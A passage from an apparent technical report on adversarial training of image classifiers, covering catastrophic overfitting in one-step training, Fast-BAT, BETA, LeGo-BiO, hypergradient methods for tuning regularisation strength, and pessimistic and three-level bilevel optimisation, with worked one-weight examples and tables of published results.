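Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real training does not meet two of the theorem's conditions, because their network contains units with kinks, where the gradient jumps, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also says that the theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training with PGD, although the training works well empirically. The evidence for the method comes from practice, where Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as ship and frog.

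A weak attack underestimates the worst-case loss and can also move the weights in the wrong direction. At w = 0.95 in the one-weight model, an attack that stops at δ = 0.1 finds a loss of 0.001, while the true worst case is about 0.0105. The gradient at δ = 0.1 is +0.0495, so the learner lowers w, away from the solution at w = 1. PGD can stop there because δ = 0.1 is a local maximum, and with small steps about 24% of random starts lead to it. The other 76% lead to the true worst case, so the average gradient is about −0.09, which raises w towards 1. Fresh random starts therefore keep occasional bad attacks from determining the overall direction of training.

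Such averaging doesn't help if the attack is wrong in the same way for most images. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that attacks far from optimal can mislead the weight update, and notes that people usually stop the attack early anyway. One-step training is the extreme case of stopping early.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network being trained with a one-step attack suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues saw a version of this on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Their FGSM-trained networks fitted the FGSM images but did poorly on unaltered ones and had no robustness to PGD. At smaller values of ε, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD, and in those cases FGSM was a reasonable choice for training.

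The failure arises because FGSM always tests the same distance from the image. The network can lower its training loss by keeping the loss small at the original image and at the end of the step, without keeping it small in between. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting in *SORA* (2026). They attacked a collapsed classifier, trained at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. A multi-step attack can stop at the harmful distances that the single step skips.

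*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern in the input. The comparison would explain why accuracy on attacked images can exceed accuracy on clean ones. The attacker computes the perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal the label. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, report this pattern on CIFAR-10. At the end of FGSM training, their network classified 75.4% of clean test images correctly, 94.2% under FGSM and 1.5% under ten-step PGD.

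*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan retrained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also saved a running average of the weights, whose accuracy under the same attack stayed at 44–46% throughout. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. The training loss therefore provided almost no gradient to push the weights back.

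The training loss does not reveal a collapse, so the simplest check is to run multi-step PGD on validation images after every epoch. Pan counts a collapse when accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. These thresholds suit CIFAR-10, where a healthy network scores about 45%, and would need adjusting for MNIST. The check also needs enough attack steps, since three-step PGD measured robust accuracy rising to 86% on a network that ten-step PGD defeated.

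Gradients show signs of the collapse earlier. Pan measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues found a measure that takes less computation, PertAlign, which compares the input gradients at the start and end of the attack step. One-step training already computes the first gradient and can get the second during the weight update with almost no extra computation. In their example, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, and the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated around batch 3,825.

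The rise in clean accuracy is the most worrying symptom for joint tuning. A tuner who chooses λ by clean validation loss, as in the published versions of the joint problem, could favour a value because its one-step training run collapsed.

Most remedies for collapse change the attack. A random start helps but does not always prevent it. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the step when the gradients at its two ends differ, and draws a different step size for each pixel. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. Two other one-step methods that work on CIFAR-10 kept only 1.9% each, so success on one dataset is weak evidence that a one-step method is safe on another.

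Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. The reset works only if the average is still robust, and it could not rescue plain FGSM training. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed when the reset was combined with a training loss that keeps outputs on clean and attacked images similar, whereas two of four runs without the reset did. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. One earlier run lost its test robustness while its validation accuracy under PGD stayed high, so the recommended check can miss a failure.

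### Fast-BAT: letting the attack respond to the weights

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, tried to fix one-step adversarial training by changing the problem it solves. Their method, Fast-BAT, builds on Fast-AT, which takes one gradient-sign step from a random starting point.

The attacker minimises its own objective, ℓ_atk. Setting ℓ_atk = −ℓ recovers the min-max problem, but the formulation allows other choices.

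Second, the attacker solves a simplified problem. Around a starting perturbation z, Fast-BAT replaces ℓ_atk with a straight-line approximation and adds a cost for moving away from z:

minimise over allowed δ: (δ − z) · ∇_δℓ_atk(z) + (μ/2)‖δ − z‖²

The solution is one projected gradient step, δ* = P(z − (1/μ)∇_δℓ_atk(z)), where P is the projection. Replacing the gradient with its sign gives the Fast-AT attack. The paper writes λ for μ, but this report uses λ for the regularisation strength.

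Third, the learner accounts for the way δ* changes with w. The full gradient of the training loss is

∇_wℓ + (dδ*/dw)ᵀ ∇_δℓ

and the second term contains the implicit gradient, dδ*/dw. In Fast-AT this term disappears, because a sign does not change under a small change in the weights, except at isolated points. In Fast-BAT it remains for every pixel strictly inside its limits. The exact formula requires inverting a large matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Zhang and colleagues set the second derivatives of ℓ_atk with respect to the pixels to zero, on the grounds that common networks are nearly piecewise linear in their inputs.

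Fourth, the learner updates the weights with both terms:

w ← w − α₁∇_wℓ + (α₂/μ) ∇_wδ ℓ_atk H ∇_δℓ

Here ∇_wδ ℓ_atk is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, with one row per weight and one column per pixel. H keeps only the pixels strictly inside their limits. Zhang and colleagues set α₂/μ to 0.1α₁.

The one-weight model shows when the indirect part of the gradient matters. Take w = 0.95, z = 0, μ = 1 and ℓ_atk = −ℓ. The attack is δ* = −0.0475, inside the budget of 0.1. The direct part of the gradient is about −0.091 and the indirect part about −0.081, so including the indirect part nearly doubles the push towards w = 1. With μ = 0.1, the attack reaches the limit at −0.1 and stays there when w changes slightly, so the indirect part is zero. This is consistent with Danskin's theorem, which does not apply at μ = 1 because the perturbation there is not the worst one.

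If ℓ_atk = −ℓ, the extra term changes the printed update in the same way as a penalty on the squared input gradient at the perturbed image, counting only the pixels inside their limits and holding the perturbation fixed. In this case, the effect of Fast-BAT is similar to that of the gradient penalties described in the previous section, although Zhang and colleagues present it as free of explicit robust regularisation. A tuner who combines it with a weight penalty would then have two regularisers to balance.

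The results compared well with those of other fast methods in 2022. The table gives averages over ten CIFAR-10 runs of 20 epochs each, with the same budget in training and testing. Gradient alignment is a penalty that keeps the input gradient similar across the allowed region.

| Method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
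| Fast-AT | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% | 23.1 |
| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% | 75.3 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% | 61.4 |

The large clean-accuracy gain at 16/255 does not require a bilevel method. Two-step PGD with a random start reached 68.04% clean accuracy in the same experiments, although its AutoAttack accuracy was lower, at 15.40%.

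Robey and colleagues object that Fast-BAT is not strictly a bilevel problem, because the attacker's objective depends on the starting point z as well as the weights. They give the attacker a different objective for a more basic reason.

### BETA: giving the attacker the right objective

The aim is to reduce classification errors, but the error on each example is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient. Training therefore minimises a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy. This is sound because the surrogate, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits how large the error can be. Robey and colleagues point out that this argument does not work for the attacker, who maximises the surrogate, because raising an upper bound need not raise the error.

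With more than two classes, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss a perturbation that causes an error. For example, with ten classes, one perturbation might give the correct class probability 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation might give the correct class 0.49 and one rival 0.51, which makes the classifier wrong but gives a cross-entropy of only 0.71. The attacker would therefore pick the first perturbation. This cannot happen with two classes, because cross-entropy then rises whenever the margin falls.

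Robey and colleagues let the attacker maximise the negative margin instead, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class:

M_j(δ) = f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ), for each wrong class j

If the largest value over all j and all allowed δ is positive, the perturbation that reaches it causes an error. If it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. The learner still minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation the attacker chose, so their objectives are no longer exactly opposite and the game is not zero-sum.

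Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), works as follows:

1. For every wrong class j, start a separate perturbation.
2. Raise M_j by repeated gradient steps, projecting onto the budget after each.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin over all classes.

With ten classes, BETA runs nine attacks per image, so ten steps take about 90 forward-backward passes, compared with ten for PGD.

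BETA mainly reduced robust overfitting, a gradual fall in robust accuracy during long training that differs from the sudden collapse described above. Robey and colleagues compared each CIFAR-10 network at its best point on validation data with the same network at the end of training. Accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 45.9% to 39.5% for a PGD-trained network, but only from 45.2% to 45.0% for a BETA-trained one. The two were about equally robust at their best points, so BETA adds little robustness if training stops at the right time. The BETA network had higher clean accuracy, 85.4% against 83.7%.

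### The case for staying with min-max

If the attack is exact, a low robust training loss limits how many training images an attacker can make the classifier get wrong. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far, for exact attacks, in concluding that training on a surrogate attack does not guarantee any improvement in robustness. When a classifier gets an image wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the largest loss within the budget is below 0.693, no allowed perturbation can cause an error. The share of training images an attacker can make the classifier get wrong is therefore at most R_ε(w)/0.693, where R_ε(w) is the robust training loss. A loss of 0.1, for example, limits that share to about 14%. The BETA formulation gives a bound that is at least as tight, because it uses the loss at one particular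 perturbation instead of the largest loss. Both bounds need an exact attack, which neither PGD nor BETA provides.

Min-max training is also simpler because Danskin's theorem removes the need for second derivatives, and the joint problem reduces to two levels if the attacker and the learner share one objective.

Recent comparisons offer little reason to give up that simplicity. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with each of more than twenty methods for 100 epochs at 8/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) added lᵖ-FGSM, which changes only the attack step of FGSM, and Pan added the method with weight resets. The table gives a selection.

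| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| lᵖ-FGSM | 46.77% | 34 minutes |
| FGSM-PCO, a bilevel method | 48.52% | 50 minutes |
| LIET, which removes label information in training | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT, which keeps clean and attacked outputs similar | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 63 minutes |
| PGD | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
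| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

FGSM scores well above zero because Pan and Yao kept the weights that did best against PGD on validation images, which let them discard any weights from after a collapse.

PGD with averaged weights, a plain min-max method, has the highest score, though Pan's method comes within 0.04 points in about half the time. Averaging the weights adds more than six points to PGD, three times the gap between Fast-BAT and its closest rival in 2022, so comparisons that don't hold such details fixed are weak evidence about which formulation is better. Fast-BAT and BETA are missing from the benchmark, and FGSM-PCO did much worse on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, which has 100 classes, scoring 19.97% against 26.90% for PGD with averaged weights. The case for min-max is weaker where computation is scarce, since Pan's method reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100, slightly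 above PGD, again in about half the time.

### LeGo-BiO: treating the attack as an external routine

Sometimes the learner has access to the perturbations but not to the program that produces them. In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) designed LeGo-BiO for this situation. The learner can differentiate its own loss but has no access to the attacker's objective. It can only submit weights w and receive a perturbation δ(w).

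Fast-BAT computes the response of the attack from a formula, whereas LeGo-BiO measures it one weight at a time. To update weight j, the learner does the following:

1. Take the previous weights w and change only weight j, by the amount s that it moved in the last update. Call the result w̃, so that w and w̃ differ by s in that one weight.
2. Run the attack on w̃.
3. Divide the change in the perturbation by s, which estimates how the attack responds to weight j.
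4. Combine this estimate with the two gradients that the learner can compute exactly:

h_j = ∂ℓ/∂w_j + [(δ(w) − δ(w̃))/s] · ∇_δℓ

5. Move weight j against h_j.

Changing all the weights at once would need only one extra attack, but it would show just their combined effect, which is not enough to update each weight correctly.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10/255 and PGD as the external attack. They measured robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten random starts.

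| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeGo-BiO | 77.18% | 39.08% |
| Fast-BAT | 76.04% | 39.84% |
| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 71.40% | 36.44% |
| Fast-AT | 73.34% | 32.56% |

LeGo-BiO scores about one point higher than Fast-BAT on clean images and just under one point lower on attacked ones, which is a near-tie given that the comparison reports no variation between runs. The comparison is also a weak test of the central idea, because the external attack maximised the learner's own loss. When such an attack is exact, the indirect term is zero by Danskin's theorem, so the term LeGo-BiO estimated matters only to the extent that PGD falls short of the maximum. An attacker with a different objective would have made the test more informative.

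The other difficulty is the amount of computation. One full sweep over the weights takes one attack per weight plus one more, and the network in this experiment has 11,172,170 weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest updating a random subset of the weights as a possible extension, and say that full sweeps suit problems with a moderate number of upper-level variables, such as hyperparameters. If λ is the only upper-level variable, a sweep calls the external routine only twice, but each call is a complete run of adversarial training.

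## Computing how validation loss responds to the regularisation strength

Differentiating the training procedure shows how the fitted weights respond to λ from a single training run, whereas LeGo-BiO would need two. The tuner wants the hypergradient, which is the derivative of validation loss with respect to λ, including the effect of λ on the fitted weights. Since λ acts only through the weights, the chain rule gives a single term:

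dL_val/dλ = ∇L_val(w*) · dw*/dλ

One backward pass over the validation images gives ∇L_val(w*). The other factor, dw*/dλ, is harder to compute. It measures how the fitted weights respond to λ. The validation loss depends on λ only through these weights, and Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) call such problems "pure-response" in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*. A gradient-based method that ignores the response therefore cannot improve λ.

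The formulas below use the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², whose gradient is λw. The same penalty therefore requires a λ twice as large as in the earlier examples.

### A hypergradient worked out by hand

In the one-weight model with ε = 0.1, the robust loss for w between 0 and 1 is ½(1 − 0.9w)², as before. Adding the penalty and setting the derivative to zero gives

w*(λ) = 0.9/(0.81 + λ), for λ ≥ 0.09

Let the validation set have two examples with x = 1 and targets 0.6 and 1.0, and let the validation loss be half the mean squared error. Its derivative with respect to w is w − 0.8. At λ = 0.2 the fitted weight is about 0.891, so this derivative is about 0.091. The derivative of the fitted weight with respect to λ is dw*/dλ = −0.9/(0.81 + λ)², or about −0.882. The hypergradient is the product of these two derivatives, about −0.080. Since it is negative, the tuner should raise λ.

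The hypergradient reaches zero when w* = 0.8, which happens at λ = 0.315. If the attacker may also perturb the validation examples, the best weight falls to about 0.772 and the selected λ rises to about 0.355. The weight's response is the same function of λ in both cases, and only the validation gradient changes. At λ = 0.2, the validation gradient rises from 0.091 to 0.12, which makes the hypergradient about −0.106.

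### Differentiating through the training steps

For a neural network, the tuner can differentiate each step of the training program instead of a formula for w*(λ). One step of gradient descent on the robust training loss R with the penalty is

w_t = w_{t−1} − α[∇R(w_{t−1}) + λw_{t−1}]

Write Z_t for dw_t/dλ and H for the Hessian of R, which is its matrix of second derivatives. Differentiating the step gives

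Z_t = [I − α(H + λI)] Z_{t−1} − αw_{t−1}, starting from Z₀ = 0

The last term is the direct effect of λ on this step. The first term carries forward the effect of λ on all earlier steps. After T steps, the hypergradient is ∇L_val(w_T) · Z_T. This technique is called unrolling.

*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to organise the calculation. Forward mode updates Z alongside the weights, as in the formula above. Reverse mode completes the training first, then works back through the steps from the validation gradient. Both give the same answer, but reverse mode needs the weights from every step.

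In the one-weight model, starting from w = 0.5 with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, five steps bring the weight to 0.879, 1.3% below its limit. But Z is then −0.797, almost 10% short of its limit, and the hypergradient is −0.063 instead of −0.080. After ten steps the hypergradient is within 1% of its limit. Z lags behind the weight because each update of Z uses a weight that has not yet settled. The survey by Grazzi and colleagues covers the general case. Under strong convexity, the error of the unrolled hypergradient shrinks like (c₁T + c₂)qᵀ with q below 1, and the factor that grows with T produces the delay.

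The value −0.063 is the exact derivative of the validation loss after five steps. Whether it is an error depends on what the developer wants, and one who always stops after five steps should use it. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues make this point about early stopping in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018), and add that unrolling can also tune settings of the training program, such as its step size.

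### Differentiating the condition for a minimum

The other derivation ignores how training reached the weights and uses only the fact that they are a minimum:

∇R(w*) + λw* = 0

This holds for every λ in some range, so its derivative with respect to λ is also zero:

(H + λI) dw*/dλ + w* = 0

The implicit function theorem guarantees that a smooth w*(λ) exists if R is twice continuously differentiable near w* and H + λI is invertible. Solving for the response gives

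dL_val/dλ = −∇L_val(w*)ᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ w*

In the one-weight model, H is 0.9² = 0.81, so the hypergradient at λ = 0.2 is −0.091 × 0.891/1.01, which is again about −0.080.

Computing the inverse is impractical for a large network. The CIFAR-10 network in the LeGo-BiO experiment has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 125 trillion entries. The tuner instead solves (H + λI)v = ∇L_val(w*) approximately for v, then computes −v · w*. An iterative solver needs only products of H with a vector, which automatic differentiation can compute without forming H. Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradient evaluations.

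The implicit formula assumes that training has converged. In the one-weight model, applying it after five steps gives −0.069, which is closer to the final −0.080 than the −0.063 from unrolling. The example favours the implicit formula because the curvature is the same at every weight between 0 and 1. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, warn that at unconverged weights the formula gives no control over the error, and the gradient it produces may not even point in a useful direction.

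### Memory and time

Here T is the number of training steps and K is a smaller number that the tuner chooses. The table lists the computing resources needed beyond ordinary training, for a single λ.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mode | one vector the size of the weights | T Hessian-vector products |
| Reverse mode | T copies of the weights | T products |
| Reverse mode with checkpoints | about 2√T copies | T products, plus repeating the training steps |
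| Reverse mode through the last K steps | K copies | K products |
| Implicit formula with a K-step solver | a few vectors | K products |

One copy of a network with a million four-byte weights takes up 4 megabytes. Training for twenty epochs on 50,000 images in batches of 100 takes 10,000 steps, so reverse mode would need 40 gigabytes to store a copy for every step. Saving the weights every 100 steps and recomputing the steps in between reduces this to about 0.8 gigabytes. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) instead ran the training steps backwards to recover earlier weights. This cut memory by a factor of 200 with momentum, which controls how much of the previous step carries over into the next, set to 0.9.

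With just one λ, forward mode avoids the memory problem. It also provides a hypergradient at every step, so the tuner can adjust λ before training ends. Its running time grows with each additional hyperparameter, whereas that of reverse mode and the implicit formula hardly changes, so those two methods are better suited to problems with many hyperparameters. Lorraine and colleagues, for example, gave every weight of a network its own penalty, which made more than 50 million hyperparameters. They had only 50 validation images and fitted them perfectly, but this reduced test accuracy.

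### Shortcuts, and when they change the sign

The influence of an early training step on the final weights fades as later steps correct it. Truncation uses this by differentiating through only the last K steps. Once the weights have converged, the truncated response is

−α[I + A + A² + … + A^(K−1)]w*, where A = I − α(H + λI)

This is the start of a Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1 + a + a² + …, whose full sum gives the exact inverse. Truncated unrolling and the implicit formula therefore give the same approximation at the minimum. The method of Lorraine and colleagues saves memory by using the final weights K times instead of storing K sets. (Their printed formula omits the leading α, which changes the size of the hypergradient but not its direction.)

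In the one-weight model with α = 0.5, A is 0.495. One term recovers about half of the true response, three recover 88% and five recover 97%. Shaban and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially with K if the training loss is strongly convex near the solution. In their experiments, truncation usually took half the time of full backpropagation and performed about as well.

They also prove that even one step gives a direction that lowers validation loss, under further conditions. One of these requires at least as many hyperparameters as weights, which a single λ for a whole network does not satisfy. A small example shows that the sign can then be wrong. Suppose the fitted weights are (1, 1), the validation gradient is (1, −0.5), and the penalised training loss has curvature 1 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. The true hypergradient is −(1/1 − 0.5/0.1) = 4, so λ should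 fall. With α = 1, one term gives −0.5 and two terms give −0.05, so the tuner would raise λ in both cases. Three terms give the right sign but less than a tenth of the right size. A short truncation underestimates the contribution of directions in which the loss is nearly flat, which are where the penalty moves the weights furthest.

A better linear solver reduces this problem. Let κ be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The error shrinks like (1 − 1/κ)^K after K terms of the Neumann series, but like (1 − 1/√κ)^K after K steps of the conjugate gradient method. With κ = 100 and K = 20, these factors are 0.82 and 0.12. Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues (2020) compared the main methods in theory and experiments in *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation*, and conjugate gradient performed best.

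Lorraine and colleagues found the opposite with a deep network. They tuned 6,659 hyperparameters of a program that alters training images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Test accuracy was 92.6% without tuning, 94.1% with the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian, 94.6% with three Neumann terms and 94.7% with three unrolled steps. Conjugate gradient was unstable and did no better than the identity matrix.

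The theoretical case for conjugate gradient rests on the assumption that each training step brings any two sets of weights closer together, which is generally untrue of deep networks. Their loss can curve downwards in some directions, and conjugate gradient relies on positive curvature. Adding λ to the curvature in every direction helps, so the linear system is hardest to solve when λ is small.

### What the attacker adds

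Danskin's theorem lets the learner ignore the attack's response when it computes the first derivative of the robust loss. The hypergradient also needs the second derivative, and there the response reappears. For one image with best attack δ*(w), differentiating ∇_wℓ(w, δ*(w)) once more gives

∇²R = ∇²_wwℓ + ∇²_wδℓ · dδ*/dw

The first term is the Hessian with the perturbation held fixed. The second measures how the gradient changes because the perturbation changes with the weights.

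As with the first derivative, pixels that a nonzero loss gradient holds at a limit contribute nothing. If every pixel is held this way, dδ*/dw = 0 and the second term vanishes. This happens in the one-weight model at λ = 0.2, where the loss gradient with respect to δ is about −0.176 and holds δ at −0.1.

A pixel at its limit must be held there firmly, a condition that Grazzi and colleagues call strict complementary slackness. They show what happens without it by minimising ½(y − x)² over y between 0 and 1. The solution equals x when x is inside that range and stays at 0 or 1 when x is outside it, so its slope jumps at x = 0 and x = 1. At these two points the solution is at a limit, but no force holds it there. A pixel in that position may stay at its limit or move away, depending on which way the weights change.

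The response term can be large when the attack can change with the weight. If a cost replaces the limit in the one-weight model, the attacker maximises ½(w(1 + δ) − 1)² − δ² and the learner minimises the resulting maximum plus the penalty. At λ ≈ 0.173, the fitted weight is 0.9 and the attack is about −0.076. The curvature of the robust loss is 0.854 with the attack fixed, but the true curvature is 1.225. Ignoring the attack's response would overestimate the response of the weight to λ by about 36%. This matters for the published versions of the joint problem that use a cost on the perturbation instead of a hard limit.

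Automatic differentiation does not reveal the omission, because PGD uses the signs of gradients and differentiating through it gives a response of zero for every pixel, as in Fast-AT. Zero is correct for pixels firmly at their limits but can be wrong for the others. The exact formula for free pixels may not help either, because it uses second derivatives. Many networks are piecewise linear in the pixels, which makes cross-entropy convex within each linear piece. A free pixel at a strict maximum must therefore sit on a boundary between pieces, where the second derivatives do not exist.

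A finite difference can include the attack's response without any such formula. To multiply the Hessian by a vector v, the tuner computes the robust gradient at w and at w + sv for a small number s, then divides the difference by s. The tuner reruns the attack at w + sv, because reusing the old perturbation would leave out the attack's response. The two attacks should share a random start, and s should not be too small, because PGD moves free pixels in jumps and dividing by s magnifies those jumps. With 40-step PGD, each product takes about 41 forward-backward passes per image, compared with one if the perturbation stays fixed.

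Treating the attacker as a separate level would take far more computation. Sato and colleagues extended unrolling to any number of levels by applying forward mode at each level. For three levels, the time grows with the product of the number of steps at the two lower levels and the number of variables at the two upper levels. With one λ and a million weights, the variables alone contribute a factor of a million.

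### When the hypergradient is zero but λ is wrong

In the one-weight model, the fitted weight stays at the corner, w = 1, when λ is below 0.09. The slope of the robust loss jumps there from −0.09 to +0.11, and the penalty adds a slope of only λ, which is too small to move the weight.

The response is therefore zero, and so is the hypergradient. A tuner who starts at λ = 0.05 would conclude that no change in λ helps, although the validation loss at w = 1 is 0.04, twice its lowest value. A more accurate linear solver would not help, because the true hypergradient is zero on this plateau. Just above λ = 0.09, the hypergradient jumps to about −0.222.

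Practical programs would usually return a different number. Gradient descent with a small fixed step keeps moving back and forth across the corner, and at λ = 0.05 it takes about four small steps up for every larger step down. Differentiating through these steps gives a response of about −1.06 and a hypergradient of about −0.21. The implicit formula gives −0.233 if the program holds δ = −0.1 fixed and −0.159 if it holds δ = +0.1 fixed. None of these values is the derivative of the solution, but here they all happen to move λ in the useful direction.

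A safer remedy is to start with strong regularisation. At λ = 1 the weight is about 0.50 and the hypergradient is about +0.08, so small steps reduce λ to 0.315 without reaching the plateau. Real datasets probably have shorter plateaus, since each image's corner affects only a small part of the average loss. Corners could still weaken the response in some directions, so a hypergradient near zero is poor evidence that λ is right unless very different values of λ give higher validation loss.

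### Several trained models for the same λ

Both derivations assume that each λ leads to one set of fitted weights. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues prove that, if the minimum is unique and training approaches it uniformly over the allowed values of λ, the best λ for T training steps approaches the best λ for the original problem as T grows. If there are several minima, training may settle in one with a higher validation loss than another, and training longer does not help.

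The optimistic version of the bilevel tuning problem chooses λ to minimise the lowest validation loss among the models that best fit the training data, while the pessimistic version chooses λ to minimise the highest validation loss among them.

For example, suppose two equally well-fitted models at λ = 0.1 have validation losses of 0.10 and 0.30, while two at λ = 0.2 have losses of 0.18 and 0.20. The optimistic tuner picks λ = 0.1 and the pessimistic tuner picks λ = 0.2. The optimistic choice is justified only if the developer can obtain the model with a loss of 0.10.

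For a linear model with a convex loss, any positive λ on a squared-weight penalty makes the solution unique, so the two problems coincide. For networks, the solution remains ambiguous. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the classifier. The pessimistic tuner guards against separate minima that classify new images differently.

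Apaydin Ustun, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning Through Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization*, tested pessimistic tuning on linear support vector machines. They limited the size of each weight instead of using a squared-weight penalty, and tuned the limits. This approach can leave many equally good solutions. They also allowed models whose training loss was up to 1 + ε times the minimum, where ε is a tolerance on training loss, not the perturbation budget.

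For the image experiment, they trained a convolutional network on MNIST and removed its last layer, leaving 100 features per image. They then fitted and tuned classifiers with 50 training and 50 validation images of the digits 1 and 7, and tested them on Fashion-MNIST. Over five random splits, the pessimistic models averaged about 97% accuracy and the optimistic ones about 86%.

We can infer little about ordinary tuning from this gap, because Apaydin Ustun and colleagues judged the optimistic settings by the worst model those settings allowed, which need not be the model that training would return. The task is also odd. Classes 1 and 7 in Fashion-MNIST are trousers and sneakers, so the score presumably depends on whether the network treats trousers like 1s and sneakers like 7s. Also, 50 images are very few for 100 features. In the group's experiments on two medical datasets with eight or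 nine features, the optimistic and pessimistic solutions coincided once there were more than 50 training and validation examples in total.

Pessimistic tuning does not replace adversarial training, because it maximises over models, not images. When Apaydin Ustun and colleagues attacked the medical test data but kept the validation data clean, pessimistic tuning helped on the diabetes data only for small perturbations and small tolerances. Adding pessimism to the joint problem would create another level of optimisation.

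Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, reduce the computation with a method called SiPBA. It keeps two sets of weights: u, which looks for a high validation loss among well-fitted models, and z, which minimises the training loss. With f for the penalised training loss, SiPBA works on the function

L_val(u) − ρ[f(λ, u) − f(λ, z)] + (σ/2)‖z‖² − σ u · z

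The ρ term penalises u when it fits the training data worse than z does, and the σ terms make the problem smooth. Each iteration takes one ascent step in u and one descent step in each of z and λ, while ρ gradually grows and σ shrinks. SiPBA needs no second derivatives. For a squared-weight penalty, the derivative with respect to λ is (ρ/2)(‖z‖² − ‖u‖²), so SiPBA raises λ when the badly validating weights u have a larger norm than the reference weights z.

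The convergence proof requires the training loss to be convex in the weights and the validation loss to be strongly concave in them. Common validation losses such as squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the weights of a linear model, so the proof does not cover tuning λ for linear models, let alone networks. For some protection against a bad training run, a tuner can currently train several times at each λ from different random starts and compare the worst validation loss at each λ. This samples only the models that training reaches, but those are the ones that matter to the developer.

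## Algorithms that solve all three levels together

The hypergradient methods above treat adversarial training as one lower level and use a separate routine, such as PGD, for the attack. Since 2021, researchers have also published algorithms that optimise the hyperparameters, the model weights and the attack in one procedure, with proofs of convergence. These algorithms fall into four families, which differ in what they use in place of exact solutions to the two lower levels.

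Most of these proofs guarantee a nearly stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero and small changes improve the objective very little. This point may not be the best λ. We write τ for the permitted error, which the papers call ε, because ε is the perturbation budget here. The algorithms apply to three-level problems in general, but we describe them with the attacker as the innermost level unless stated otherwise.

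### Nested unrolling

Sato and colleagues replace each lower problem with a fixed number of gradient steps and differentiate through all of them:

1. Hold λ and w fixed, and take T₃ gradient steps on δ from a fixed starting point.
2. Differentiate through those steps to get the gradient of the learner's objective, including the attack's response to w, and take one step on w.
3. Repeat until w has taken T₂ steps.
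4. Differentiate through the T₂ steps, including the attacks inside them, and take one step on λ.

The second step is the same algorithm applied to a problem with two levels, so the method is recursive. It works in forward mode, carrying the responses Z_w = dw/dλ and Z_δ = dδ/dλ along with the variables:

Z_w ← A_w Z_w + B_w

Z_δ ← A_δ Z_δ + B_δ + C Z_w

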